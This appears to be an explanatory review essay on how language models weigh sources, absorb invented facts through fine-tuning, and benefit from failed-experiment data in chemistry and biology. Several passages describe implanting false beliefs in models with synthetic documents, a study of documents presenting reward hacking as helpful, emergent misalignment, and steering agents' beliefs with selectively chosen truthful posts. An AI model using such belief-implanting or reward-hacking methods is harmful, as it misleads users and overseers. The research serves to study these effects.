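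The researchers replaced most of the names with aliases, which were random strings such as "xyz". Some training documents define an alias, for instance xyz as Cleopatra. Each definition begins with one of two tags, also random strings, which represent two sources. Other documents contain a question about an alias and its answer, for instance that xyz was a queen. The answers always fit definitions that begin with one tag and always contradict definitions that begin with the other. An alias defined as Socrates with the second tag, for example, might be described as someone who lived in the United Kingdom.

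| Stage | People | Definitions in training | Questions and answers in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | Reliable tag | Fit the definition |
| 1 | 1,000 | Unreliable tag | Contradict the definition |
| 1 | 400 | None | Use the alias |
| 1 | 400 | None | Use the real name |
| 2 | 320 | Reliable tag | None |
| 2 | 320 | Unreliable tag | None |
| 2 | 320 | New tag | None |
| 2 | 240 | None | None |

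In the second stage, the model read only definitions, about people who had not appeared in the first. The tags were the only clue to which definitions were right. The researchers then asked all six questions about each new person and scored the answers as if every definition were true.

The model answered questions about people more accurately when their definitions carried the reliable tag. Its prediction error on the definitions themselves was almost the same for both tags, so it had learned to reproduce the two sources about equally well but made more use of the reliable one. The result held on average over 20 runs, each with new tags, aliases and groups of people. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect implicit meta-learning because the first stage of training changed how the model learned in the second, although nobody had designed the training to do that.

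### How far the trust goes

The researchers describe the difference as small but statistically significant. The unreliable tag effectively labels a definition as false, yet the model still absorbed some of the tagged content. In the first stage, it answered questions about people with contradicted definitions slightly worse than questions about people with no definition, even though ignoring the contradicted definitions would have helped.

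The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable at one billion parameters. That threshold may depend more on factual knowledge than on trust in sources, since a model that hasn't learned where Socrates lived cannot detect that an answer contradicts his name. A model with only about 19 million parameters showed a weak version of the effect on a number task that required no outside knowledge.

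The effect also depended on word order. It appeared when the alias came before the person's name in the definition, but when the alias came after the name, the model could not use the definition to identify the alias. This matches an earlier finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Real sources can state facts in either order, so a model might benefit from a reliable source only when the source states facts in an order the model can use.

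When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on definitions with the new tag than on those with the reliable tag. A model that ranked sources sensibly would have put an unknown source between the reliable and unreliable ones. They could not explain this result, although the model did better with the reliable tag when they combined both stages into one.

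They also varied how well the tags matched the answers. When a tag was right only half the time, the model ignored it. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the unreliable one wrong 95% of the time, the model relied more on the tag than on the evidence. It absorbed the reliable source's few wrong definitions more than the unreliable source's few right ones, although the training answers showed which definitions were right. A model that treated journals this way would keep using a retracted article because most of what the journal prints is sound.

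"Reliable" in this experiment means "in agreement with other text". Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could make a bad source look reliable. If most pages about wet hair include the claim that it causes colds, a forum that repeats the claim will look reliable. A tag that marks a source as reliable also doesn't reveal missing reports, such as unpublished drug trials.

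### Why a label might change learning

One proposed explanation concerns how training adjusts a model's parameters. For each batch of text, training computes a gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters would increase the prediction error fastest, and moves the parameters the opposite way. If *g* is the gradient for a definition, *h* the gradient for a question about the same person and *η* the step size, then a step on the definition changes the error on the question by about −*η*(*g* · *h*). The step therefore reduces the error on the question when the two gradients point in similar directions, and has almost no effect on it when they are at right angles.

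Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that after the first stage, the model's gradients align more for the reliable tag than for the unreliable one. They measured the angle between the gradients for the second-stage people before the model had trained on any text about them, and found the predicted difference. Training in small batches is known to favour states in which gradients align, and the effect did weaken as the batches grew. But the model's answers also got worse overall with larger batches, so that test is inconclusive.

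Another explanation is that the model might store definitions differently according to their tags and learn to look up only the reliable ones when it answers. To test this, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from the model's internal activity, to tell which tag had introduced an alias. With the standard word order, the probe did no better than guessing, so the model is unlikely to retrieve the tag while answering. It could still look only where it stores reliable definitions. This explanation is compatible with the previous one, which concerns what training encourages rather than how the model stores the result.

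*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the effect as a kind of inference from training data, in which a source's reliability is a hypothesis that explains why its statements fit the rest of the data. This account fits the model's behavior but does not identify the internal process that produces it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues make a similar point about the idea that the tags come to mean "is" and "is not". They consider the idea insightful but say it would not have predicted the result, because nothing in training requires the model to apply those meanings to new people.

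### Web addresses as labels

These results all come from toy data, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues list repeating the experiments on real training text as future work. In real pretraining, a page's web address is a natural label. Developers could put it at the start of each document, where the model can use it to predict what follows.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that models learn more from the same amount of text when each document begins with its domain name, the part of the web address that identifies the site. Full addresses worked about as well, but addresses with the domain removed worked much worse. The paper suggests that a model may learn to prioritize documents from useful sources. But labels written by another model that gave only the topic also worked about as well as domain names. A label such as "technology leader biography"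 doesn't indicate who wrote the page, so much of the gain may come from grouping similar documents together.

Later papers also found that web addresses help, but they differ on which part helps. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that adding a page's address made the model's prediction error fall faster during training. The researchers removed the addresses for the last tenth of training so that the model would also work on text without them. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that the domain alone helped less than the full address. According to the paper, the domain mostly reflects a page's format and quality, while the rest of the address mostly reflects its topic. The model paid most attention to the opening characters, which are nearly the same for every page, but that attention contributed nothing to the improvement.

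Sites also differ greatly in how many documents they supply. In the collection used for the domain-name experiments, the 0.2% of sites with the most documents supplied 41.6% of the data, roughly a thousand or more each. The top 2% supplied 65.1%, with more than a hundred each. The remaining third or so came from sites with fewer documents, which give a model little opportunity to learn how reliable each site is. A district newspaper or a healer's own page would probably be among them.

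These experiments measured general ability, not whether a model trained with source labels gives less weight to a folk remedy it has read about on a forum. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, proposes training with source labels as a way to teach that skill. According to the paper, a model in pretraining rarely reads two documents on the same subject together. To notice a disagreement, the model has to compare the new document with what it has already learned, which carries no clear record of its source. The models trained with labels so far are small and lack modern post-training, so it is unclear how much a full-scale model would gain.

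### Training on documents about false facts

Researchers have also fine-tuned models on invented documents and measured how much the models absorb. Sutradhar and Roger used this method before asking models whether made-up places were real.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. For each fact, they generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and academic papers, and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The facts ranged from plausible news, such as a golfer rejecting a contract, to violations of basic physics.

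One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test whether the model would use the false figure, the researchers asked it to write software for a smart oven or describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen. The trained models generally applied their implanted facts in such tasks, except for the most absurd facts. They also kept most of the implanted facts after four rounds of argument with another model that pointed out contradictions.

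When the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, its use of the implanted fact fell only slightly. Longer reasoning did not help a different model, Qwen3-32B, in tests of up to about 1,200 tokens (word-like pieces of text). In one example, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F is common advice, but it still chose 450°F.

Slocum and colleagues found about the same effect whether the documents attributed the claims to famous people and institutions, to believable fictional ones, or to nobody recognisable. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the effect on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. It mattered more that the documents agreed with one another and stated the false fact clearly. The source may have mattered little because all 40,000 documents made the same claim, and the result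 could differ if documents made conflicting claims.

The model usually needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents before it adopted a false fact. A popular misconception could easily appear in more documents than that, but a rumour on one obscure page falls far short.

A warning inside the documents may not work better than one given afterwards. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) fine-tuned models on statements about invented places, such as that the capital of Andoria is Copperton, each phrased in ten ways. The models then rated Copperton far more likely than another city after "The capital of Andoria is", but they rated it almost as likely after "The capital of Andoria is not". They had learned that the words go together without learning what the sentence claims.

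If a denial and an assertion teach a model the same pairing of words, a model may still learn much of the content of a document marked as false. Similarly, the model absorbed part of the text tagged as unreliable. But Zhang and colleagues used only a few simple sentences, and the damage was also shallow. After that training, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 answered every direct question correctly but only 58% of multiple-choice questions. When the text gave the facts only indirectly, so that the model had to work out the link, it answered 99% of the multiple-choice questions correctly.

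A label can still limit how far a belief spreads. Slocum and colleagues put a short marker before each invented document and mixed in ordinary web pages, because otherwise the model kept mentioning the implanted fact in unrelated conversations. Sutradhar and Roger trained a model with each fact stated in the prompt. It used the facts better than the original model did when given them in a prompt, but gave them up when a user pushed back over several turns. Training without the facts in the prompt produced firmer beliefs. When the aim is for a model to discount a source, a belief that stays tied to its label is better, and this result suggests that clear labels make such beliefs easier to produce.

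Content implanted through training does not always affect a model's behavior as widely as its designers hope. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test to score well) as helpful to developers. An earlier method had stated the same view in a prompt. The researchers hoped that a model with this view would not become harmful in other ways after learning to cheat, but the documents did not provide that protection.

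### Signs of truth inside the model

A model's outputs are an imperfect guide to what it has absorbed, so researchers also look at its internal activity. They show it many statements known to be true or false, record the activity, train a linear probe to separate the two groups, and apply the probe to new statements. The method that made a 2023 model reject the question about ego depletion adjusted activity along a direction like those that probes find, which suggests that models use this signal when they answer.

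When Slocum and colleagues applied such probes to the implanted facts, the probes usually classed the false fact as true and the original truth as false, except, again, for the most absurd claims. In a harder test, the researchers put 20 false and 20 true facts into one smaller model and trained probes specifically to find the false ones. These probes caught most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones, including all the invented news from after the model's original training. So a model may keep some internal sign that a claim is false even while using it, but perhaps not when the claim is plausible.

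The trace that the probe detected may reflect word choice rather than disbelief, since invented documents contain more words of surprise than ordinary web pages do. The model that had learned a false law of gravity also behaved inconsistently. It used the law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used probes to study the opposite case, a model that produces false statements because it is role-playing. They had models play 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin, and tested statements that the character would have accepted but that are now considered false, such as that an invisible aether carries light. The probes scored statements on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

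Prompts and example answers made the model imitate Darwin convincingly but barely moved this internal scale. Fine-tuning moved it more, depending on the kind. The table's middle row shows a method that trains a model on a written description of a character's voice and worldview. The last row shows emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model harmful in general.

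| Training (Llama 3.3 70B) | Shift towards "true" | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers written in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character description | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row can't be compared directly with the others because its shift of 0.28 was measured on different statements, which deny or endorse historical atrocities. The second row shows why behaviour alone can mislead. A model trained this way defends the aether as often as a misaligned model defends its claims, as a good actor would, but its internal scale moves less than half as far.

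Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that probes may track something related to truth, such as how coherent a statement is or how likely it is to appear in text, rather than truth itself. That would be a serious flaw for errors inherited from the written record, because popular myths appear often in text.

The two studies seem to disagree about prompts. In Slocum and colleagues' standard test, a prompt alone led the probes to classify the false fact as true. Slocum and colleagues used the most convincing of 20 attempts to persuade the model that the fact was true, while Sturgeon and colleagues asked the model to be someone else. A model may well treat an argument and a role differently. If so, it can keep track of what Darwin would have said without adopting his physics. Pretraining on old books requires this separation between source and belief. The separation fails when the text presents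 a falsehood as plain fact, as a forum or an almanac does.

### Weighing sources while reading

Models also use sources after training, when they search the web or read documents a user supplies. The source is then in the model's input, so the model can take it into account directly.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about one detail, such as the birth date of a fictional person. They attributed each table to a made-up government agency, newspaper, social media user or named individual, and asked which detail was right. They invented the people and sources to keep the models' existing knowledge from affecting the result. They measured the influence of the sources by how much adding them changed the probability a model gave an answer.

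Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual, and overall the models ranked government first and newspapers second. All of them preferred a table with any source, even a random username, to one without. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. A preference for government agencies would have helped a reader of the antidepressant trials, since the FDA had the fuller results.

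Repetition overrode these preferences. When the social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models switched to it, with an average shift of about 30 percentage points. When two different users each had a table, the shift was about 34 points. When both users were listed above a single table, it was only 6 points. The models responded mostly to repeated text, when they should have counted independent sources.

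An instruction to assess the sources and ignore repetition helped but usually did not restore the original order. Fine-tuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, to answer as it would have without the repeated table. Combined with a prompt to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by up to 79% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences, including for types of source that were not in the fine-tuning data.

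In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models preferred one source more strongly when asked which was more credible than when choosing between facts. In 38, they named one source as more credible but favoured facts from the other. A model's correct answer about which source is more credible is therefore weak evidence that it will favour that source when choosing between facts.

These results come from forced choices without step-by-step reasoning, and many models rarely chose the option of answering that the conflict could not be settled. The tables also removed differences in style, which matter in real documents. Earlier work that Schuster and colleagues cite found that models favour passages that are more relevant to the question, that match what they already know or that another language model wrote, though none of these traits makes a passage true. Slanted wording also sways models, as it did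 when they rated cancer treatments from trial abstracts.

A source's track record may be a better guide to its reliability than its type. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), a study of scientific and spiritual testimony, describes related research in which models adjusted their trust in other participants based on how those participants had performed. It also describes a benchmark that uses news sites with independently scored reliability to test whether a model misjudges a site or judges it correctly but gives that judgement too little weight, the latter being the gap between identifying an error and discounting it.

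A newspaper that is right about election results may be wrong about vitamins, so a single trust score for each source can mislead. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* tests this by giving fictional informants identical track records and asking models to judge their claims about natural or spiritual causes.

### Truthful posts and false conclusions

Checking sources fails when every source is accurate but someone has chosen which ones the reader sees. Hu, He and colleagues tested this in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), using 1,090 rumours from six news events on Twitter. They showed language models selections of truthful posts that suggested a rumour without stating it, then asked whether the posts supported the rumour.

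Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. In one case, a model was shown a count of 13 people among reports of a café siege and concluded that there were 13 hostages, although no post connected the two. Acceptance stayed above 50% when five copies of a model voted, and when another model reviewed the copies' reports and the original posts. The copies had read the same selection of posts, so their agreement added little evidence.

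In this study, a rumour is a claim that no single post established. It may still be true, because people often reach correct conclusions by combining true statements. In tests with invented worlds where the researchers knew every fact, models responded similarly to posts that supported a conclusion and posts that only seemed to. The strength of a model's response therefore does not show whether the evidence justifies it.

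Hu and colleagues then added a check on whether any one post directly supported the claim, and gave the model the result. Across four models, this raised decision accuracy by 5.6 to 29 percentage points. It worked best for claims about a single fact, such as a number or a name, which made up about three-quarters of the rumours. A causal claim usually needs several pieces of evidence, so a rule requiring direct support from one post could exclude good conclusions along with bad ones.

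The check also examines only the posts the model is given. It can show that 13 people were not necessarily 13 hostages, but not that someone left out a post giving the correct number. It also could not reveal the antidepressant trials that companies never published.

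## Returning failed experiments to the record

Unpublished failures can correct a model only if someone adds them to the record, and researchers have begun to measure how much this helps. Chemistry suits such tests because chemists run many reactions that fail but mostly publish the ones that work.

### Chemical reactions that failed

Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025), in *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, started with a language model trained on 396,145 reactions from US patents. Chemists can write a molecule as a string of characters, so a language model can learn to predict a reaction's product from its starting materials. This model's top prediction was correct for 59% of patent reactions outside its training data.

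The researchers then turned to a narrow family of reactions, in which a halogen atom such as bromine attaches to a ring in a molecule. The halogen could attach at several positions, and the data set gives the correct one for each reaction. The data set contains no failures, so the researchers created them by moving the halogen to a wrong position. This gave them 220 successes and 748 failures for training. To imitate a field where successes are rare, they also made a version with only 22 of the successes and all the failures.

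Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the products it is shown, so it can't learn directly from a wrong product. Toniato and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier to tell successful reactions from failed ones. The language model then proposed products, and the classifier's outputs served as rewards that trained the model to favour products the classifier labelled successful. Companies use human ratings to train chatbots in much the same way.

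The table shows how often each model's first answer was right on 164 successful reactions kept out of training.

| Successes in training | Fine-tuned on successes only | Trained with rewards, using successes and 748 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 54.9% | 58.6% |
| 220 | 68.5% | 63.2% |

With 22 successes, using the failures as well improved the result by 3.6 percentage points, or about six of the 164 test reactions. Fine-tuning on the 22 successes alone had not improved on the starting model. With 220 successes, the model that also used failures did 5.3 points worse than the one trained only on successes. The failures may not have caused this drop, because the two columns differ in training method as well as in data. Training with rewards may work less well than training on direct examples when there are plenty of examples.

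The model also learned much more from a success than from a failure. Fine-tuning on 220 successes instead of 22 raised its accuracy by 13.6 points, almost four times the gain from 748 failures. A wrong product rules out only one possibility, while a correct one gives the answer.

These failures were probably more informative than those in a real laboratory. There were 3.4 failures for every success, and one published example lists five wrong products alongside the right one. If a ring has six open positions, five failures identify the sixth by elimination. The version with 22 successes kept the failures for molecules whose successes the researchers had removed, so some of those successes may have been recoverable in this way.

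Toniato and colleagues therefore also used real results from automated screening, in which chemists run many combinations of ingredients and conditions and measure how much product each yields. They counted yields of 1% or less as failures. When successes were scarce, the model trained with failures had the right product among its ten best guesses in 44.1% of test cases, compared with 42.7% for fine-tuning. When it had every available success to train on, its accuracy was 89.1%, compared with 87.7%. The gains are consistent but small. Only 9 of 130 high-yield products had a failed counterpart made from the same starting materials, so the model had few direct contrasts to learn from.

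Training with rewards was also unstable. Toniato and colleagues made five random splits of the halogen data, and in one split the classifier classified only 64% of its test cases correctly. Both training methods did worst on that split. The researchers recommend repeating such experiments over more splits, which takes more computing.

### Hypotheses with measured outcomes

Failures could also help a model judge how likely a hypothesis is to be true. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, built a benchmark called EDB-Bio from 96,000 biological hypotheses with measured outcomes. Two of its three sources are large laboratory screens, which store every result, including the uninteresting ones. One records how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, and the other which genes cancer cells need in order to grow. The third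 is a catalogue of published links between genetic variants and human traits.

A model receives a hypothesis and up to 16 related results, then estimates the probability that an experiment it has not seen supported the hypothesis. In one example, the hypothesis is that the cancer drug encorafenib increases the activity of a certain gene in a line of stomach cancer cells. The related results are that the drug lowered the gene's activity in a line of lung cells and raised it in a line of skin cells.

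Igoe and colleagues measured ranking with AUROC, the chance that a true hypothesis gets a higher probability than a false one. Guessing gives 0.5. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.752 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.737. The researchers scored the probabilities themselves with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower is better. Exactly half of the test hypotheses were true, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

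| Source of the hypotheses | Share of positive results in the source | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Ibis0, trained on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and gene activity | about 9% | 0.338 | 0.339 | 0.215 |
| Genes that cancer cells need | 9.7% | 0.292 | 0.268 | 0.179 |
| Genetic variants and traits | most | 0.202 | 0.257 | 0.186 |
| Average | | 0.277 | 0.288 | 0.193 |

On average, both leading models did worse than the constant answer, mainly because their probabilities were too low.

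### Pessimism or a realistic base rate?

The test contained far more true hypotheses than ordinary screens do, so low probabilities on it don't necessarily contradict the idea that models inherit optimism from a literature full of successes. A model that assumes 9% of such hypotheses are true, then reads evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, should answer 28%. On a test where half the hypotheses are true, the right answer is 80%, so the model would look badly underconfident even though it would be correct in an ordinary screen. Answering 9% every time would give a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.42 on this test, but 0.08 in a screen where 9% of hypotheses were true. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25 on both.

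Several details fit this explanation. The published example prompts for the two screens define what counts as support but omit that half the hypotheses are true. In the drug data, 88% of the related results shown to the model were inconclusive, which would also lead a careful reader to expect few true hypotheses. Claude's probabilities were much better calibrated on the genetic variants, where positive results are common in the source, than on either screen.

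When Igoe and colleagues told the models to start from a probability of 50%, however, calibration improved only modestly and the ranking got worse. Calibration should have improved more if a mistaken base rate were the whole problem and the models had followed the instruction. The models also changed their probabilities more after each new result than the outcomes justified, although random variation in their answers somewhat exaggerates this effect.

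The low probabilities are therefore weak evidence that the models have not inherited optimism from the literature. The models did not expect success everywhere, but these probabilities were for screens in which most results are null and reported as null, and the prompts included many of those null results. The social science simulations, in which models found effects that people had not shown, drew on a literature in which null results are less visible.

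A model's probabilities before it sees any evidence would be more informative, and the benchmark includes that condition. Igoe and colleagues report the results as the average probability given to the correct verdict, true or false. On a balanced test, a model that answered 90% every time and one that answered 9% every time would both score 50%. Comparing the raw probabilities with the 9% rate in the screens would show whether a model's initial estimates are too high.

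### Training on outcomes

Igoe and colleagues then trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on the benchmark's outcomes to produce Ibis0. They used a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the best expected score for stating the probability the evidence supports. The reward was 1 minus the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. If hypotheses with certain evidence are true 30% of the time, answering 30% gives an average penalty of 0.21, while answering either 10% or 50% gives 0.25, so exaggeration and excessive caution both lower the reward.

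In the version of the model that answers without reasoning first, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies fell from 0.310 to 0.032, and the score for ranking hypotheses rose from 0.661 to 0.773. A version that outputs a number directly instead of writing one scored higher on ranking, at 0.820.

This kind of training needs failed experiments, because if every hypothesis in the training set were true, the model would get the highest reward by always answering 100%. The published literature is close to such a set, which is why complete screens are so useful. The researchers did not vary the number of failures, so the experiment does not show how many a model needs.

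The balanced training set may also have taught Ibis0 that half of all hypotheses are true. Models trained on two of the three sources and tested on the third kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration, but almost none of the improvement in separating true hypotheses from false ones. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that calibration may have carried over because every source was equally balanced. In a real screen where 9% of hypotheses were true, Ibis0 would probably be far too confident, and someone would have to adjust its probabilities to the new base rate.

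A simpler correction achieved much of the gain without retraining. The researchers fitted a formula with two adjustable numbers to half of the outcomes and used it to rescale the probabilities for the other half. Claude's average Brier score improved from 0.277 to 0.200, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 0.288 to 0.206. This correction also needs a sample of known outcomes that includes failures.

The trained model was also useful for choosing experiments. Igoe and colleagues had it calculate which of 16 possible experiments would reduce uncertainty the most. The first experiment chosen this way gave about 2.5 times as much information as the one the best leading model picked when simply asked to choose. However, a version of Ibis0 both guided the choices and measured the information gained, which may have favoured it. When the researchers instead measured progress towards the correct conclusion, the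 advantage over Claude was slight.

Most of the researchers work at Edison Scientific, a company that builds AI systems for science, and so have a commercial interest in the method. They released the data, code and models, which lets others check the results. They also report that the training evidence included the outcomes of 53% of the genetic-variant test hypotheses, a flaw in their benchmark. Removing all such overlaps changed the trained models' average scores by no more than 0.006.

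### AI systems that read and write papers

The absence of failed experiments from the record could matter more when AI systems search the literature, propose hypotheses, write papers and review them. Chauhan argues that each stage would favour positive findings, so a system's output would be more one-sided than the literature it read.

The argument starts from what Chauhan calls the null result gap, the share of published hypotheses presented as successful minus the share that hold up. For psychology, Chauhan puts the share presented as successful at about 0.92 and takes the share that hold up, 0.36, from the success rate of a project that repeated 100 studies. The gap is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. Chauhan estimates gaps of about 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology, and describes all three estimates as rough.

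The DARPA replications' success rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on the measure. With those rates, the same calculation would give gaps from 0.63 down to 0.17. A failed replication also does not prove that a hypothesis is false.

Chauhan then estimates how much an AI system would amplify the bias by multiplying a factor for each stage: 1.4 for searching, 1.3 for writing and 1.2 for automated review, which gives 2.18. Nobody measured these factors in a working system. Chauhan chose 1.4 with reference to the study of researchers who left null results from survey experiments unwritten, which did not examine search tools. Chauhan cites research on models that overgeneralise in summaries for the 1.3, and research on automated judges that favour longer answers or the first answer for the 1.2. None of this research measured a preference for positive results over null ones at the relevant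 stage.

Chauhan shows that lower factors still amplify the bias, since even 1.1 at each stage multiplies to 1.33. But the definition requires every factor to be at least 1, so no choice of numbers could represent a system that corrects the bias. A search tool that deliberately looked for failed replications would need a factor below 1.

Multiplying the psychology gap of 0.56 by 2.18 gives 1.22, but a difference between two shares can't exceed 1. Chauhan treats this as a sign of saturation, not as a probability. The factor can also be applied to the odds. If 92% of the record is positive, the odds are 11.5 to 1, and multiplying them by 2.18 gives about 25 to 1, or 96%. The gap would grow only to 0.60. On this reading, a single pass can add little distortion to a record that is already 92% positive, and most of the distortion was there before any AI system read it.

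A greater worry is that the imbalance can grow with each round if AI-written papers enter the collections that later systems search or train on. Claims that these systems copy from one another can then be mistaken for replications. Chauhan compares this to model collapse, in which models trained on their own output gradually lose the rarer parts of the original data. In science, those parts would include null results and failed replications.

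Whether the loop makes the record more or less skewed toward positive results depends on what the AI systems publish. Suppose a field has 1,000 papers, 92% of them positive, and AI systems add another 1,000. If they publish only successes, the positive share rises to 96%. If they publish the same mix, it stays at 92%. But if they run real experiments, of which 20% succeed, and publish every result, the share falls to 56%. Software can record each failed run with almost no effort, so automated research could make the record more complete than human research has.

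So far, the evidence covers only parts of the loop. Chauhan reports that the company GPTZero counted 100 invented citations in 51 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Lee cites an estimate by Pangram Labs that AI had written 21% of 75,800 peer reviews for ICLR 2026, another such conference. Both companies sell tools for detecting AI-written text. Their figures show that AI-generated material is already entering research, but they don't measure whether it favours positive results.

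*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites a finding that, in simulated research, language models could extend known results but consistently failed to notice anomalies that should have led them to abandon a hypothesis. The paper attributes this to the lack of failed tests in training data. Other causes are possible, such as a general tendency to continue with whatever the prompt has set up.

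### Lee's case for publishing failures

Lee argues for publishing failed experiments partly because they have become faster to find. When researchers had to find and read every report themselves, looking for someone else's failed attempt could take longer than repeating it, so leaving failures unpublished was a reasonable way to save time. A language model can search thousands of reports in moments, so even a dull record of failure may now be worth keeping.

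Lee expects three benefits. Researchers could find out which ideas others had already tried and abandoned. Models could train on text that shows how often experiments fail. And models that review papers could learn what flawed work looks like. Lee cites Toniato and colleagues as early support for the second benefit, but predicting a chemical product from a few hundred labelled reactions is a very different task from judging research after reading prose about failures.

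Lee does not want to publish every failed experiment, and sorts failures into three types. Some experiments fail because of a poor method, such as too small a sample. Others are sound and show that an effect is absent or small. For the rest, nobody can tell which explanation is right. Mixing the three types could mislead a model, since an underpowered trial of a good drug would look like evidence that the drug is useless.

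Lee says these claims are untested. They rely partly on an analogy with senior scientists, who learn from their own failures, and a text model may not benefit in the same way. Researchers would also need a reason to do the extra work, and companies may not want competitors to learn from their mistakes.

To test the claim, Lee proposes giving models different background material before they forecast clinical trials. Models would receive no background, only related successes, only related failures, both, or both with an explanation of why each failure occurred. Lee predicts that successes alone will make forecasts worse and that explained failures will help most. Lee would score the forecasts with AUROC, which would not change if a model lowered every probability by the same proportion, so the experiment would also need a measure such as the Brier score.

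### Which failures can be recovered

Some unpublished failures still exist in usable form. Trial registries hold many results that journals never printed, and the survey programme that revealed the unwritten null results had the data from its experiments. Automated screens are an even better source because the equipment records every reaction or gene, whatever the outcome. Toniato and colleagues report that many collections of failed reactions are inaccessible or in formats that software can't read, a problem that money and effort could fix.

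Laboratory notebooks probably record far more failed experiments than published papers do. *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence* recommends electronic notebooks, which store experiments in a systematic format, to help chemists share negative results. Chauhan proposes databases that list each null result with its hypothesis, protocol, effect size and origin, so that a search for an idea would also find the attempts that failed. Chauhan also proposes that developers disclose how much of an AI system's source material consists of null results and whether it includes earlier AI-written reports.

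A notebook entry can still be hard to interpret. If a reaction produced none of the expected product, the starting materials may not have reacted, or they may have formed something the chemist did not look for. Toniato and colleagues note that the literature often leaves this unclear. If the entry gives only "failed", a reader also cannot tell whether the reaction is impossible or the flask was contaminated.

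Other failures cannot be recovered from the record because nobody wrote them down. *When Yield Prediction Does Not Yield Prediction* reports that reaction data often include the main product but omit the yield or the side products. An idea that a researcher considered for an afternoon and dropped leaves even less of a record, as does a remedy that someone stopped taking without telling anyone.

Chemists sometimes fill such gaps with artificial failures. *Enhancing chemical synthesis* describes this approach for reaction databases, where low-yield examples are scarce. The approach works only when someone knows enough to invent a realistic failure. Toniato and colleagues warn that pairing ingredients with random products teaches a model little. They could create useful failures only because they already knew the correct position of the halogen. If the owner of a closed restaurant never described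 her decisions, there is no correct answer to work from, and an invented account of the failure would only repeat its writer's theory of why restaurants close.
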